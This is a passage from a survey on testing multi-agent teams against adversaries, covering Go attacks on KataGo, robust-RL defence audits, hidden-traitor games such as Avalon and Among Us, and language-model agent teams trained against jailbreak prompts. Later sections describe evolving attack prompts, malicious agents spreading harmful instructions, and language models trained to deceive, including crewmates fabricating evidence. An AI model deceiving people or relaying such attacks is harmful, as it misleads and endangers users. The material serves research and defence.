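### Telling a robust team from a failed attacker

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) met this problem in the two-player board game Go. They alternated between training an attacker against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and training KataGo to resist it. In three of the nine rounds, the new attacker won relatively few games against the latest version of KataGo, so that version looked robust. The attacker from the final round then beat every version. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three earlier attackers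 had got stuck during training.

One way to catch such cases is to play every attacker against every saved team, as they did. Another is to compare the learned attacker with simple scripts. If it does less harm than a random or scripted attacker, it is not the best response. For this reason, Savcı tests against both a trained exploiter and a fixed script and reports the worse result.

Giving the attacker more power can't improve the team's worst case, because the attacker can leave that power unused. An attacker with a budget of ten forced actions can stop at eight, a second traitor can copy a loyal member, and an attacker that sees the full state can ignore it. So if the team's measured return rises when the attacker gets a larger budget, a second traitor or more information, the stronger attacker has failed to learn.

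Training an attacker against an easier target also helps to separate the two explanations. If an attacker trained with the same settings can't damage an ordinary team, the settings are probably at fault. If it can, its weights are a better starting point than random ones for training against the robust team. The Go attackers similarly started by learning to beat the program when it searched very little.

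Measured robustness can vary with the attack's random starting point and the training seed. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reran its attack from five random starting points and kept the lowest success rate, which was 3 to 8 percentage points below the single-start result. Across three training seeds, the average success rate of its best method under attack stayed between 94.6% and 95.1%, but the rate in its worst test condition ranged from 72.5% to 84.2%.

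### A 2026 re-evaluation of published defences

Tuning an attacker's settings on one team and reusing the most damaging ones on other teams saves compute, but it can make the other teams look too robust. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, tested this with single simulated robots whose observations an attacker could alter slightly. They ran one learned attacker with the same 432 settings against six defences and identified the most damaging 5% of settings for each defence. These sets overlapped little, so the settings that did the most damage to one defence were often ineffective against another.

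They then evaluated each defence against 2,328 learned attackers of three kinds. Earlier studies had typically used 30 to 200 attackers. Each cell shows the return without an attack, then the lowest return under any of these 2,328 attackers.

| Defence | Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | Penalises policies that react to small changes in observations | 4903 / 3796 | 3555 / 1129 | 6129 / 401 |
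| Radial | Optimises a bound on the training loss under attack | 4054 / 4028 | 3487 / 859 | 3114 / 543 |
| SA-ATLA | Trains against an attacker that learns to alter observations | 5401 / 343 | 3261 / 869 | 6132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | Trains against an attacker that picks a harmful action, then alters observations to induce it | 4294 / 1934 | 3106 / 615 | 5781 / 1624 |
| WocaR-RL | Adds a critic that estimates the worst case | 5666 / −89 | 3317 / 596 | 6403 / 185 |
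| Advis | Reweights ordinary episodes to estimate the return under attack | 4781 / 4111 | 2600 / 1569 | 4627 / 2155 |

WocaR-RL has the highest return on two of the three robots when there is no attack, but the lowest on all three under attack. On Hopper, every defence except Advis lost more than two-thirds of its return.

Andam and colleagues developed Advis and reimplemented the other methods in the table themselves, without an extra penalty that some published versions include. They also chose each method's final settings using the full set of attacks whose results they report, which makes every method look somewhat better than it should. The large losses are still hard to dismiss, because a successful attack is direct evidence of weakness.

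The choice of summary statistic can hide such weaknesses. In one comparison of five agents, both the mean and the median over attackers favoured an agent whose score some attackers reduced to almost nothing. Andam and colleagues recommend the minimum, or the average over the most damaging few per cent of attackers. The minimum seems right for a deliberate traitor, which can choose its strategy, while that average depends less on a single result.

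Testing the six defences took about 8,300 CPU-hours per robot, and testing a team requires separate attackers for each seat. Random search takes less compute. Samples of 7 to 56 settings never beat the strongest attack from a full grid, but the larger samples came closer. The work covered here includes no comparable audit of team defences so far, and the comparisons of ROMANCE, WALL and IBAL come from the papers that introduced them.

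### The 82,620-experiment study

The broadest evidence on whether one test can stand in for another comes from Li, Mao and colleagues. They trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for agents with different roles, on 18 tasks in four environments:

| Environment | Tasks | What the agents control | Typical episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | 6 | Two hands that push, stack, turn or catch objects | 80 steps |
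| Drone swarm | 6 | Drones that fly to goals without colliding | 1,600 steps |
| Traffic | 3 | Signals on a grid of 25 intersections, or the speeds of vehicles in a line | 1,000 steps |
| Voltage | 3 | 6, 22 or 38 solar inverters that keep a power grid within its limits | 200 steps |

The robot-hand and drone tasks are simulations of real machines, and the other two environments draw on real traffic and grid data.

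Six of the 13 disturbances distort observations. They use random noise, a one-step worst-case attack or a learned attack, and affect either all agents slightly or one agent more strongly. Another six change actions in the same ways. The last varies the physical environment, such as the size of obstacles, with the worst of 50 samples recorded.

The 15 hyperparameters, or training settings, include network size, activation function, learning rates, discount factor and amount of exploration. Changing one at a time from its default gave 34 versions. Each version received 27 scores: one for ordinary cooperation, 13 during a disturbance and 13 after one. With five seeds,

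$$5 \times 18 \times 34 \times 27 = 82{,}620.$$

The headline number is therefore a count of scores, which by this arithmetic come from 3,060 trained teams. The whole study took about 230,000 hours on RTX 4090 graphics cards.

Few of the disturbances resemble a Byzantine teammate. In the main text, the single-agent attacks have a strength of 0.2, so an agent whose actions are attacked misbehaves on about a fifth of its steps. The appendix instead lists a probability of 1 for the learned single-agent action attack. If the appendix is right, one of the 13 conditions has a fully Byzantine teammate.

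### Withstanding a disturbance and recovering from it

Li, Mao and colleagues distinguish robustness from resilience, or recovery. Robustness is the expected return while a disturbance $u$ is active, averaged over disturbances. Recovery is the expected return after it has stopped, starting from the state $s_u$ in which it left the team:

$$J_{\text{recovery}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u}\Big[\sum_{t \ge t_u} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_{t_u} = s_u\Big].$$

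Here $t_u$ is the time when recovery begins. For a power grid, for example, robustness is how much supply the grid maintains during an earthquake, and recovery is how well it restores normal operation afterwards.

A team can have either property without the other. In one drone task, two drones with distorted observations got near their goals but kept drifting off them. Once the distortion ended, they reached the goals normally. In another task, the drones coped with more and larger obstacles, with only minor collisions. But when they started from an unfamiliar position close to the goal, one accelerated too hard and overshot, and both then struggled to settle.

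A high recovery score may reflect robustness rather than an ability to recover, because each team starts from the state that its own disturbed episode reached. A team that resisted the disturbance well therefore gets an easier start. Starting every team from the same set of disturbed states would separate the two abilities.

A tester could end a teammate's hijacking partway through an episode, restore its loyal policy, and compare the team's return from then on with that of an ordinary team started from the same state. This would reveal defenders that keep distrusting a teammate after it becomes reliable again. Full recovery is sometimes impossible, as in SMAC, where a unit that died during the attack stays dead.

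### What carries over between disturbances

Teams that cooperated better were also more robust under mild disturbances, but this link weakened as disturbances became more damaging. The trend was close to linear, with a correlation of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for recovery. A floor effect may explain part of the trend, since a disturbance that ruins nearly every team leaves few differences between teams for cooperation to predict.

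The trend was weakest for disturbed actions, the category most similar to having a traitor on the team. The correlation for robustness was only 0.37 in this category and was not statistically significant. It rose to 0.69 when Li, Mao and colleagues left out MADDPG, which withstood disturbed actions unusually well.

Robustness also did not reliably carry over between disturbances to observations, actions and the environment, or between disturbances to the whole team and to one agent. Li, Mao and colleagues call these kinds "uncorrelated", but their tests show only that correlations are lower between kinds than within a kind, not that correlations between kinds are zero.

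The tests also seem to use too many data points. Thirteen disturbances form 78 pairs, but the reported degrees of freedom imply 156 values, as if each pair were counted twice. For the comparison between whole-team and single-agent disturbances, they imply 144 values, the size of a full 12-by-12 table that includes each disturbance's correlation with itself. If the tests did include these extra values, the evidence is weaker than it looks, especially for the second comparison, which was only just significant for robustness ($F = 4.36$, $p < 0.05$).

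The study cites EIR-MAPPO as an example of failed transfer, describing it as robust to hostile actions but vulnerable to corrupted observations. But EIR-MAPPO's own tests, which distorted one member's observations, suggest that it is robust to this too. Testing each kind of disturbance separately still makes sense despite these objections, because the extra work is small compared with the harm of wrongly assuming that robustness carries over.

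### What tuning alone achieved

Li, Mao and colleagues then chose the best combination of settings for each task. This improved cooperation by 52.60% on average, robustness by 34.78% and recovery by 60.34%, without any robust training method. In half of the 18 tasks, changing a setting mattered more than changing the algorithm.

These gains probably overestimate future gains, because the researchers chose the settings using the same scores they report, and the best of many noisy candidates usually does less well on a new test. The ERNIE result is better evidence because the settings came from ordinary teams and still improved ERNIE's cooperation by 89.43% and its recovery by 82.96%, in addition to the robustness gain mentioned earlier.

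Early stopping has the same problem. The algorithm measures cooperation, robustness and recovery at each evaluation and keeps the version with the highest total. On average this raised robustness by 13.62% and the other two scores by less than 3%. The chosen version's total can't be lower than the final version's, because the algorithm used those same scores to choose it. A designer who uses early stopping should reserve different attackers for the final test.

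Some of the advice also depends on the task. Parameter sharing, in which all agents use one network, often hurt in the four main environments, but turning it off on SMAC's 3m map reduced MAPPO's return from 18.62 to 11.58. A fair comparison between a robust method and an ordinary one requires tuning both, because otherwise the robust method's advantage may come from better settings.

### Attackers that adapt after deployment

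A deployed team usually keeps the same policy, while an attacker can observe it and improve through trial and error. The developer of the Go program KataGo added positions from a known attack to its training, and the defended program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the defended program, which raised the attacker's win rate to 92% with 8% of the compute used for the defence.

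Nine rounds of adversarial training only partly protected the Go program. The final version reliably beat all the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's training compute, won 81% of games against it. The new attacker won less often when the program searched further ahead. A Go attacker is openly an opponent, so these figures don't carry over to teams with hidden adversaries. They do show that beating every earlier attacker is weak evidence that a program will beat the next one.

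*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar failure in StarCraft II. The protection from PATROL, a defence based on adversarial retraining, collapsed when the number of attackers changed and they were retrained against it. The same paper proposes the attack, so an independent test would be more convincing.

If a team's policy is frozen and the team starts each episode afresh, an adapting attacker can't do more average damage per episode than the best response. Adaptation determines how soon the attacker reaches that level. To measure this, step 4 can record how many episodes each attacker needs before the team's return falls below a chosen level. An attacker that needs two million episodes would take 2,000 days if it could practise only on the deployed team, at 1,000 episodes a day. With a copy of the policy and a simulator,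 it could finish practising before its first real attack.

### What online adaptation would require

Defenders that adapt online must first detect the attack. Suppose 5% of ordinary episodes and 40% of attacked ones fall below the failure threshold. An alarm that goes off after at least three failures in ten episodes gives a false alarm about 1% of the time and catches a constant attack 83% of the time. If the traitor attacks in only one episode out of ten, the alarm goes off less than 5% of the time. The alarm also needs a measure of success in deployment, which a simulator provides but the real task may not.

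The team then has to learn from data that the traitor helped to produce. As Sun and Wang's result implies, a traitor that holds back can keep the team from finding out which choices are dangerous. Updates also have to reach the loyal members without the compromised one altering them. Each updated team should face all the earlier attackers again in case it has forgotten how to handle them.

Adapted defences also need testing against new attackers. In simulated computer networks, *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) trained attackers in four runs against fixed defenders and kept the most successful. It then compared the original and adapted defenders over 1,000 episodes per scenario. This kind of comparison shows whether adaptation helps against a known attacker, but measuring what remains exploitable requires training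 another attacker against the adapted defenders.

A fixed rule for updating the team is itself a policy with a long memory, so an attacker can learn to provoke a harmful update and then exploit it. Testing for this requires training an attacker against the frozen update rule over many consecutive episodes, which multiplies the computation needed.

A simpler response to an alarm is to switch to a cautious policy that has already passed the tests. A traitor could set off the alarm on purpose, but if the cautious policy is as robust as it was in testing, the team would lose only the difference between its ordinary return and the cautious policy's.

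## Hidden-traitor games as a test

In the party games Avalon, Werewolf and Among Us, a traitor whom the others identify usually loses, whereas in most of the benchmarks described so far, being noticed does a traitor little harm. The majority have to cooperate without knowing whom to trust, while a hidden minority who know everyone's side work against them. The games also have clear winners and experienced human players, and a simulator records everyone's true role, so researchers can check whether each player's suspicions are correct.

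In Werewolf, also called Mafia, the werewolves secretly kill a player each night, and each day the group votes on whom to eliminate. In Among Us, crewmates carry out tasks around a map while an imposter tries to kill them unseen. When someone reports a body, the players discuss and vote on whom to eject. In Avalon, players stay in for the whole game and get most of their evidence from a series of missions.

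### The rules of Avalon

The five-player game has three loyal players and two spies, and the spies know who each other are. Each round, one player proposes a team of two or three for a mission, and all five vote on it publicly. If a majority approves, each team member secretly chooses success or failure. Loyal players must choose success, and the mission fails if anyone chooses failure. The players learn how many team members chose failure but not which ones.

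The spies win if three missions fail or if the group rejects five proposals in a row. If three missions succeed, a spy called the Assassin gets one guess at the identity of Merlin, a loyal player who knows who the spies are. The spies win if the guess is correct, and otherwise the loyal side wins, so Merlin has to hide this knowledge throughout the game.

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a player can face at least $10^{56}$ distinguishable situations, compared with $10^{14}$ in two-player limit poker.

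### What one mission reveals

Suppose A is loyal and isn't Merlin. Two of the other four players, B, C, D and E, are spies, so there are six possible pairs, and each player is a spy with probability 0.5. B and C go on a mission and it fails, which rules out D and E as the pair. If the other five pairs are equally likely, B is a spy in three of them and D in two, so B's probability rises to 0.6 and D's falls to 0.4.

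The five pairs are equally likely if spies always sabotage and A learns only that the mission failed. But Avalon also reveals the number of fail votes. If spies always sabotage, a single fail vote also rules out B and C as the pair, since together they would have cast two. Four pairs remain, and each teammate's probability of being a spy returns to 0.5. But A now knows that one spy is B or C and the other is D or E, so if B later turns out to be loyal, C must be a spy. A player that keeps only a separate probability for each teammate loses this information.

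A spy can also let a mission succeed. The table shows the probability that B is a spy, then the probability that D is, assuming each spy on the mission independently sabotages it with the chance shown.

| Chance of sabotage | No fail votes | One fail vote | Two fail votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 / 1 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1 / 0 |
| 50% | 0.38 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 1 / 0 |
| 20% | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.64 / 0.36 | 1 / 0 |

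If A assumes that spies always sabotage, one successful mission clears B and C. If A assumes that spies sabotage only half the time, the same success lowers the probability that B is a spy to 0.38, and a second success lowers it to 0.27. Holding back therefore helps a spy most against players who expect constant sabotage. But each success also gives the loyal side one of the three it needs, so a spy can't hold back for long.

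### DeepRole

Serrino and colleagues built DeepRole, a program that plays five-player Avalon without talking. It extends counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), an algorithm used in poker programs. CFR plays the game against itself many times, calculates how much better each action would have done than its current strategy, and makes the better actions more likely. It converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but isn't guaranteed to with five players.

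DeepRole keeps a joint belief over whole role assignments. There are ten possible pairs of spies, two choices of Assassin within each pair and three choices of Merlin, which makes 60 assignments. For an assignment $\rho$ and a public history $h$, the belief is

$$b(\rho \mid h) \;\propto\; b(\rho)\;\mathbb{1}[\rho \text{ is consistent with } h]\;\prod_i \pi_i(h \mid \rho),$$

where $b(\rho)$ is the prior and $\pi_i(h \mid \rho)$ is player $i$'s contribution to the probability of that history. The middle factor is necessary because CFR computes each player's contribution separately. After B and C's mission fails, the product alone would leave some probability on both of them being loyal.

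The full game is too large to search, so 45 neural networks, one for each combination of mission score and proposal number, estimate the value of later positions. Training them took about 48 hours on 480 processor cores and one graphics card. A version of DeepRole with neither the consistency check nor the networks' specialised output layer did worse than both the full program and a version that lacked only the output layer.

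DeepRole then played with people on the website ProAvalon, in 2,189 mixed games. The human players knew which players were programs. These are the win rates of the fifth player in a group:

| The other four players | Human as fifth player | DeepRole as fifth player |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | 38.8% | 46.9% |
| Humans | 48.1% | 60.0% |

Serrino and colleagues conclude that DeepRole is better than people both as a teammate and as an opponent. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. In the top row, DeepRole has the advantage of playing with copies of itself. The 60.0% comes from only 80 games, with a standard error of 5.5 points. DeepRole was also a spy in 43 of those games (54%, compared with an expected 40%), and spies win more often. Adjusting for this gives about 58%, and the remaining lead of 10 points is less than twice its standard error.

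### Hidden Agenda

A robot's loyalty has to be inferred from how it moves, but Avalon gives players a few discrete choices. *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2022) introduced a research game closer to the robot problem. Four Crewmates collect fuel cells on a two-dimensional ship while one Impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. A vote starts when a Crewmate who is out of the beam's range sees it fired, or after 200 steps without a vote. Players can't talk, but they can see and react to one another's votes for 25 steps. A player who ends with at least half the votes goes to jail.

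The experiments compared two kinds of agent, each in ten training runs of a billion steps. One was a standard actor-critic agent with memory. The other, the Hidden-Agenda Agent, had two additions that used the true roles, but only during training. Its critic received everyone's role and distance, and an extra loss trained its memory to predict who the Impostor was. EIR-MAPPO later used the same kind of labelled training for its belief network.

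With the standard agent, the Impostor came to dominate in all ten runs, mostly by freezing the Crewmates. With the Hidden-Agenda Agent, the Impostor came to dominate in only five. In three others the Crewmates won mainly by voting the Impostor out, and in two mainly by finishing their task. This difference is unlikely to be luck, but the experiments don't show which addition to the agent caused it.

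The Crewmates learned to identify the Impostor sooner in the runs they won than in the other runs. By the end, prediction error was similar in all the runs. Kopparapu and colleagues explain that once one side wins quickly, the other gets too little signal to learn a counter-strategy. A poor result in such a game may therefore reflect how training began more than what the agents could have learned.

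In the runs where Crewmates won by finishing the task, they tended to work in pairs, and partners usually voted the same way. This resembles the "buddy system" that people use in Among Us, where a partner can report an attack. However, each agent trained with the same four others in fixed roles, and Kopparapu and colleagues did not test the Crewmates against a new Impostor.

### Teaching language models to discuss

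Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025) added conversation in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter language model to play a text version of Among Us with four crewmates and one imposter. After a crewmate reports a body, each player speaks twice, using at most about 20 tokens (word fragments) each time, and then everyone votes.

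Winning and finishing tasks gave the model little information about which remarks had helped. Sarkar and colleagues therefore had the game ask each crewmate, before the discussion and after every message, whom it would vote for. This supplied two further training signals. The listening loss is

$$L = -\log \pi(q \mid \tau^i),$$

where $q$ is a vote for the true imposter and $\tau^i$ is everything crewmate $i$ has seen and heard. The speaking reward is the change in the crewmates' total belief in the right answer:

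$$r = B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}, \qquad B = \sum_k \pi^k(q \mid \tau^k).$$

For example, if a message changes the probabilities that three crewmates assign to the true imposter from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the total rises from 0.9 to 1.2 and the speaker earns 0.3.

Crewmates trained with both signals won twice as often as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from the listening loss. Without it, even a model that had already learned to identify imposters soon went back to voting at random.

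When all the crewmates trained together, they learned conventions that let them win almost every game at first but were useless elsewhere. In some runs, they stayed silent and voted out whoever spoke. In others, they waited in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. An imposter that knew the convention could easily defeat them. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by freezing one crewmate's policy during training, so the others couldn't rely on it to follow a new convention.

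They then trained new imposters against the crewmates, and new crewmates against those imposters, over several rounds. The crewmates' win rate settled between 0.51 and 0.56 in three independent runs. The imposters learned to imitate crewmates' speech and accuse someone else, and crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them. The stable win rate is good evidence of robustness to attackers of this kind, but both sides used the same small model, and a more capable imposter might do better.

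### Results from 2026

Larger models have the same difficulty learning from wins and losses. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters. When the only reward was winning, the average reward in Werewolf reached about 0.88 and then fell to 0.38. Rewarding correct inferences worked better, raising one model's accuracy in judging who was loyal in Avalon from about 55% to 78%. The gains were largest later in the game, when there was more evidence to combine.

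They also trained all the loyal players in Werewolf together, with rewards for identifying wolves and for getting others to vote against them. In nine-player games, the loyal side's win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. In 100 games against each of nine other models playing the wolves, the win rate ranged from 72% (Kimi-K2.5) to 96% (Qwen3-4B).

None of those wolves had trained against the finished team, so the figures are weak evidence about the worst case. The same policy also played every loyal role, so some of its success may come from conventions shared between its copies, which Sarkar and colleagues had taken care to prevent. The preprint is also unfinished in places, with a placeholder for one model's Avalon training curve.

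Other studies test general-purpose models without training them on the game. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran about 31,500 eight-player Werewolf games between models current in February 2026. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview ranked highest and did well in both loyal and werewolf roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning had trouble as the Seer, a loyal player who has to share private information about other players without arousing suspicion.

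GPT-5 mini did badly in every role, but *SocialGym* (2026) found that when the model played on the loyal side in Werewolf, 77% of its votes were for a werewolf, compared with 39% for random voting. The two results come from games with different rules and opponents, but they suggest that finding traitors more often than chance isn't enough to win against strong players.

Results also depend heavily on which model plays the traitor. In *QUACK* (2026), which uses a game similar to Among Us, a loyal side played by Claude Opus 4.7 won 90.0% of games against an impostor played by the same model, but 63.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the impostor. Testing the loyal side only against its own model would have made it look much safer than it was. Judging by the percentages, each pairing played about 30 games, so the win rates are imprecise, but a difference this large is probably real.

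### What carries over to other teams

Players in these games know how many traitors there are, which makes inference much easier. In the Avalon example, suspicion of B and C reduces suspicion of D and E because there are exactly two spies. A fail vote also proves that a traitor was on the mission, since loyal players can't cast one. Suppose instead that B, C, D and E are robots, each independently compromised with probability 5%, and that a mission by loyal robots fails by accident 10% of the time. If compromised robots always sabotage their missions, a failed mission by B and C raises B's probability of being compromised from 5% to about 27% and leaves D's at 5%. A designer can make a game more realistic by varying the number of traitors, sometimes to zero, and adding accidental failures.

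The games also give players time to talk and a way to remove suspects. A marine in SMAC has neither, so it has to protect itself through its own actions. How the discussion is run affects whether it helps. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a Mafia study by Huang and Xiao in which language-model agents identified traitors better when everyone spoke at once than when nobody spoke, in all nine group compositions tested, with 8 to 46 players. Taking turns removed most of that benefit. In groups of 70, agents that read eight statements a day did worse than silent ones.

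Traitors in these games have their own ways to win, and the rules limit what they can do. An Avalon spy can sabotage only the missions the group has approved it for, and it needs three missions to fail. An attacker in a warehouse may need only one collision, and a broken robot isn't trying to win anything. A Merlin who tells everyone the truth will probably lose the game to the Assassin, but in a real team, a member that knows who is compromised should usually say so.

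Many of these tests also leave out physical deception, such as pretending to work. *Lies We Can See* (2026) introduces a version of Among Us in Minecraft, where agents see images, move through a continuous space and can mislead others through actions as well as words. Success there would be more relevant to robots than success in a text game.

Agents that do well in any of these games can therefore combine weak evidence about loyalty while someone is trying to mislead them, but they might not notice a traitor when they have no reason to expect one.

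### Training better deceivers

This kind of training also makes agents better at deceiving. Sarkar and colleagues reversed the speaking reward for their imposters, so they earned reward by leading crewmates away from the truth. Zhang and colleagues trained models to play the Minion, a role in One Night Werewolf that knows who the werewolf is and wins with it. The Minion's reward depended on turning the other players' votes against someone innocent. With one model, DeepSeek-7B, this training raised the werewolf side's win rate by 48.0%. Zhang and colleagues warn that the same skills could be used to manipulate people.

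Loyal players also learn to deceive. Sarkar and colleagues found that crewmates often made up evidence to get the imposter ejected. Training rewarded them for moving other players' beliefs towards the imposter, whether or not their arguments were honest.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that Werewolf is a safe place to study deception because researchers can measure, without real-world harm, how well a model manipulates others and detects manipulation. Some evidence suggests that deception in these games is still limited. Milkowski's *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied 1,100 games of Among Us between language-model agents and found that impostors mostly equivocated instead of lying outright, and that this rarely helped them win.

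The sandbox argument is convincing for testing existing models but weaker for training, because a model keeps what it has learned when it is used outside the game. Training separate networks for attackers and defenders reduces the risk, since the designer can deploy the defenders and keep the attackers private. The defenders' reward also needs to discourage false claims, and it could do this by penalising claims that contradict the simulator's record of where everyone was and what they did.

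## Training teams of language-model agents with attackers among them

Outside games, teams of language models share practical work such as solving maths problems or writing code. One agent may plan, another carry out the plan and a third check the result. Each action is a whole message, and the shared reward is usually success at the task. A compromised agent does harm through its messages, which its teammates read and build on. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that the models treat one another's output as trusted text, so one agent's summary can pass a harmful instruction to the next.

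A team of language-model agents with attackers among them can fail by giving a wrong answer or a dangerous one, such as help with a crime. Most of the training work tries to prevent dangerous answers. Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the team's final output is harmful.

### How much damage one member does

In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added one malicious model to a group of five ordinary ones, all based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. They made the malicious model in several ways, including prompting it to do harm and training it by reinforcement learning with the reward inverted. When the models gave feedback on one another's answers, the prompted model cut accuracy on school maths problems from 66.7% to 38.3%, while the model trained on inverted rewards barely changed it, leaving it at 66.3%. When the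 models debated instead, accuracy was 65.3% without the model trained on inverted rewards and 72.6% with it.

The inverted-reward model did more damage on other tasks, but these results show how it differs from a best-response attacker. It was trained alone to give bad answers and never practiced misleading this particular team.

A team can also be less safe than its members even when none of them is compromised. In *Train Locally, Learn Together*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests from the StrongReject benchmark to Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model. The attack success rate was 59% for one copy working alone and 82% for a chain of four copies with different roles. Researchers therefore need to compare an attacked team's score with the same team's score when every member is loyal.

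### Evo-MARL: attack prompts that evolve outside the loop

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-MARL*, trained a chain of three agents: an analyst, a solver and a verifier. The agents share one set of weights and differ in their role prompts. The attacker is a pool of prompts, with no trained model behind it. Training works as follows:

1. Choose one agent at random as the first victim, and take an attack prompt from the pool.
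2. Insert the attack text into the victim's response and into the responses of the agents after it, to imitate an attack that spreads.
3. Reward the agents for the final answer. Update their weights with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to the same prompt and makes the better-than-average ones more likely.
4. Score each attack prompt by how well it worked. Keep the successful ones, and produce new ones by altering them at random (mutation) and combining parts of them (recombination).

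Step 4 needs only a score for each prompt. This suits text because usable gradients for prompts can be difficult or impossible to obtain, as Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*.

The agents receive a reward of 1 if their final answer is safe and 0.5 if it is correct, and penalties if it is unsafe or wrong. If the penalties are the same size as the rewards, a safe but wrong answer scores 0.5 and an unsafe but correct one scores −0.5, so any safe answer scores higher than any unsafe one.

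The table shows results before and after training for two sizes of Qwen2.5. The first three columns are attack success rates, where lower is better.

| | HarmBench | JailBreakV | MultiJail | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 69% → 48% | 22.6% → 17.4% | 17% → 13% | 43% → 48% |
| 3 billion parameters | 76% → 68% | 51.7% → 46.5% | 43% → 36% | 57% → 60% |

Pan and colleagues' tests on HarmBench and JailBreakV come closest to testing agents with a bad teammate. A vulnerable model that reads images answered first, and three agents then decided in turn whether to agree with it. Pan and colleagues counted only the cases in which the attack had already succeeded against the first model. Even after training, the three agents let harmful output through in about half or two-thirds of the HarmBench cases.

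The 21-point drop on HarmBench is probably real, but the smaller changes are less certain. The maths test had only 100 problems, so gains of 3 to 5 points could be due to chance. No team in the experiments was trained on a fixed pool of prompts, so it's unclear whether evolving the prompts helped.

### AdvEvo-MARL: attackers that learn with the team

In *AdvEvo-MARL*, the same group (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the prompt pool with attackers that learn. They first trained the attackers on about 4,000 harmful requests rewritten to get past a model's refusals. Without this warm-up, the attackers would rarely succeed early on and have little to learn from. In the main stage, the attackers write new attack prompts while the task agents work on maths problems, and reinforcement learning updates both sides. Unlike in Evo-MARL, the agents don't all share one model.

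The rewards are

$$R_{\text{attacker}} = -\alpha s + \gamma f, \qquad R_{\text{defender}} = \alpha s + \beta t + \gamma f.$$

Here $s$ is 1 for safe output and −1 for unsafe output, $t$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $f$ is a small reward for following the required format. A defender's reward depends on its own message as well as the team's final output, so a defender that sends an unsafe message doesn't get the full reward even if its teammates correct it.

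In the first half of training, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The two weights swap for the second half. Without the format term, the reward for a safe but wrong answer then falls from 0.5 to −0.5, while the reward for an unsafe but correct answer rises from −0.5 to 0.5. The second half therefore favours unsafe correct answers over safe wrong ones. This may help preserve accuracy, but a designer who cares most about safety should keep $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$.

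To make learning steadier, the algorithm compares each agent's reward with the average for its own side, $G$:

$$\hat A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} R_i.$$

Pan and colleagues report that training became unstable without this comparison, and that the defenders' replies got about 13% shorter near the end. As written, the formula would stop the attackers from learning to attack, because all the attackers in an episode share the same outcome $s$. Subtracting their average cancels $s$ and leaves only differences in format. The code presumably averages over several episodes.

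The tests used teams of three in three layouts. In a chain, each agent reads only the message before its own. In a tree, two agents talk and a third summarises. In a complete layout, everyone reads everyone. In the NetSafe attack, one randomly chosen member receives a malicious personality. These are the attack success rates before and after training:

| Layout | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
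| Chain | 11.9% → 6.9% | 21.8% → 1.0% |
| Tree | 27.7% → 2.0% | 16.8% → 6.9% |
| Complete | 42.6% → 0.3% | 33.7% → 0% |

Two other attacks altered the messages between agents or the user's instructions. The trained teams' worst result against these was 17.7%, compared with 37.4% for the untrained teams. On maths, coding and science questions, the 3B teams lost at most 3 points of accuracy, and the 7B team improved slightly on all of them.

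The percentages suggest that about 100 NetSafe questions were used, so differences of a few points mean little, but the drops in the complete layout are too large to be chance. Untrained agents that checked each input before answering also scored 0% in that layout, so training was not the only way to achieve the drops. In the tree layout, however, the untrained agents' rates were 22.8% and 38.6%.

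Harmful content also spread inside some trained teams. The contagion rate is the share of agents that behave unsafely at any point, even if the final answer is safe. According to the paper's text, this rate is below 35% for the trained teams in every setting, but the results table has values up to 50.4%. An agent that runs code or sends emails could do harm before a teammate corrects the final answer.

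A more basic problem is that the malicious member in the NetSafe test apparently runs the same trained model as its teammates, with a different profile. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the malicious member refusing to misbehave. In the complete layout, the contagion rate for the trained 7B team was only 2.6%. If that rate counts the malicious member, it would have been at least 33% had that member misbehaved every time. Running the malicious member on an untrained model would give a clearer test of the loyal members.

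### Evolving prompts or training attackers

Pan and colleagues kept the attackers out of Evo-MARL's training loop to avoid conflicting objectives. This concern is strongest when all agents share weights, because one network would have to learn both to write attacks and to resist them. Using separate models for the two sides, as AdvEvo-MARL does, removes most of this conflict but requires more computation.

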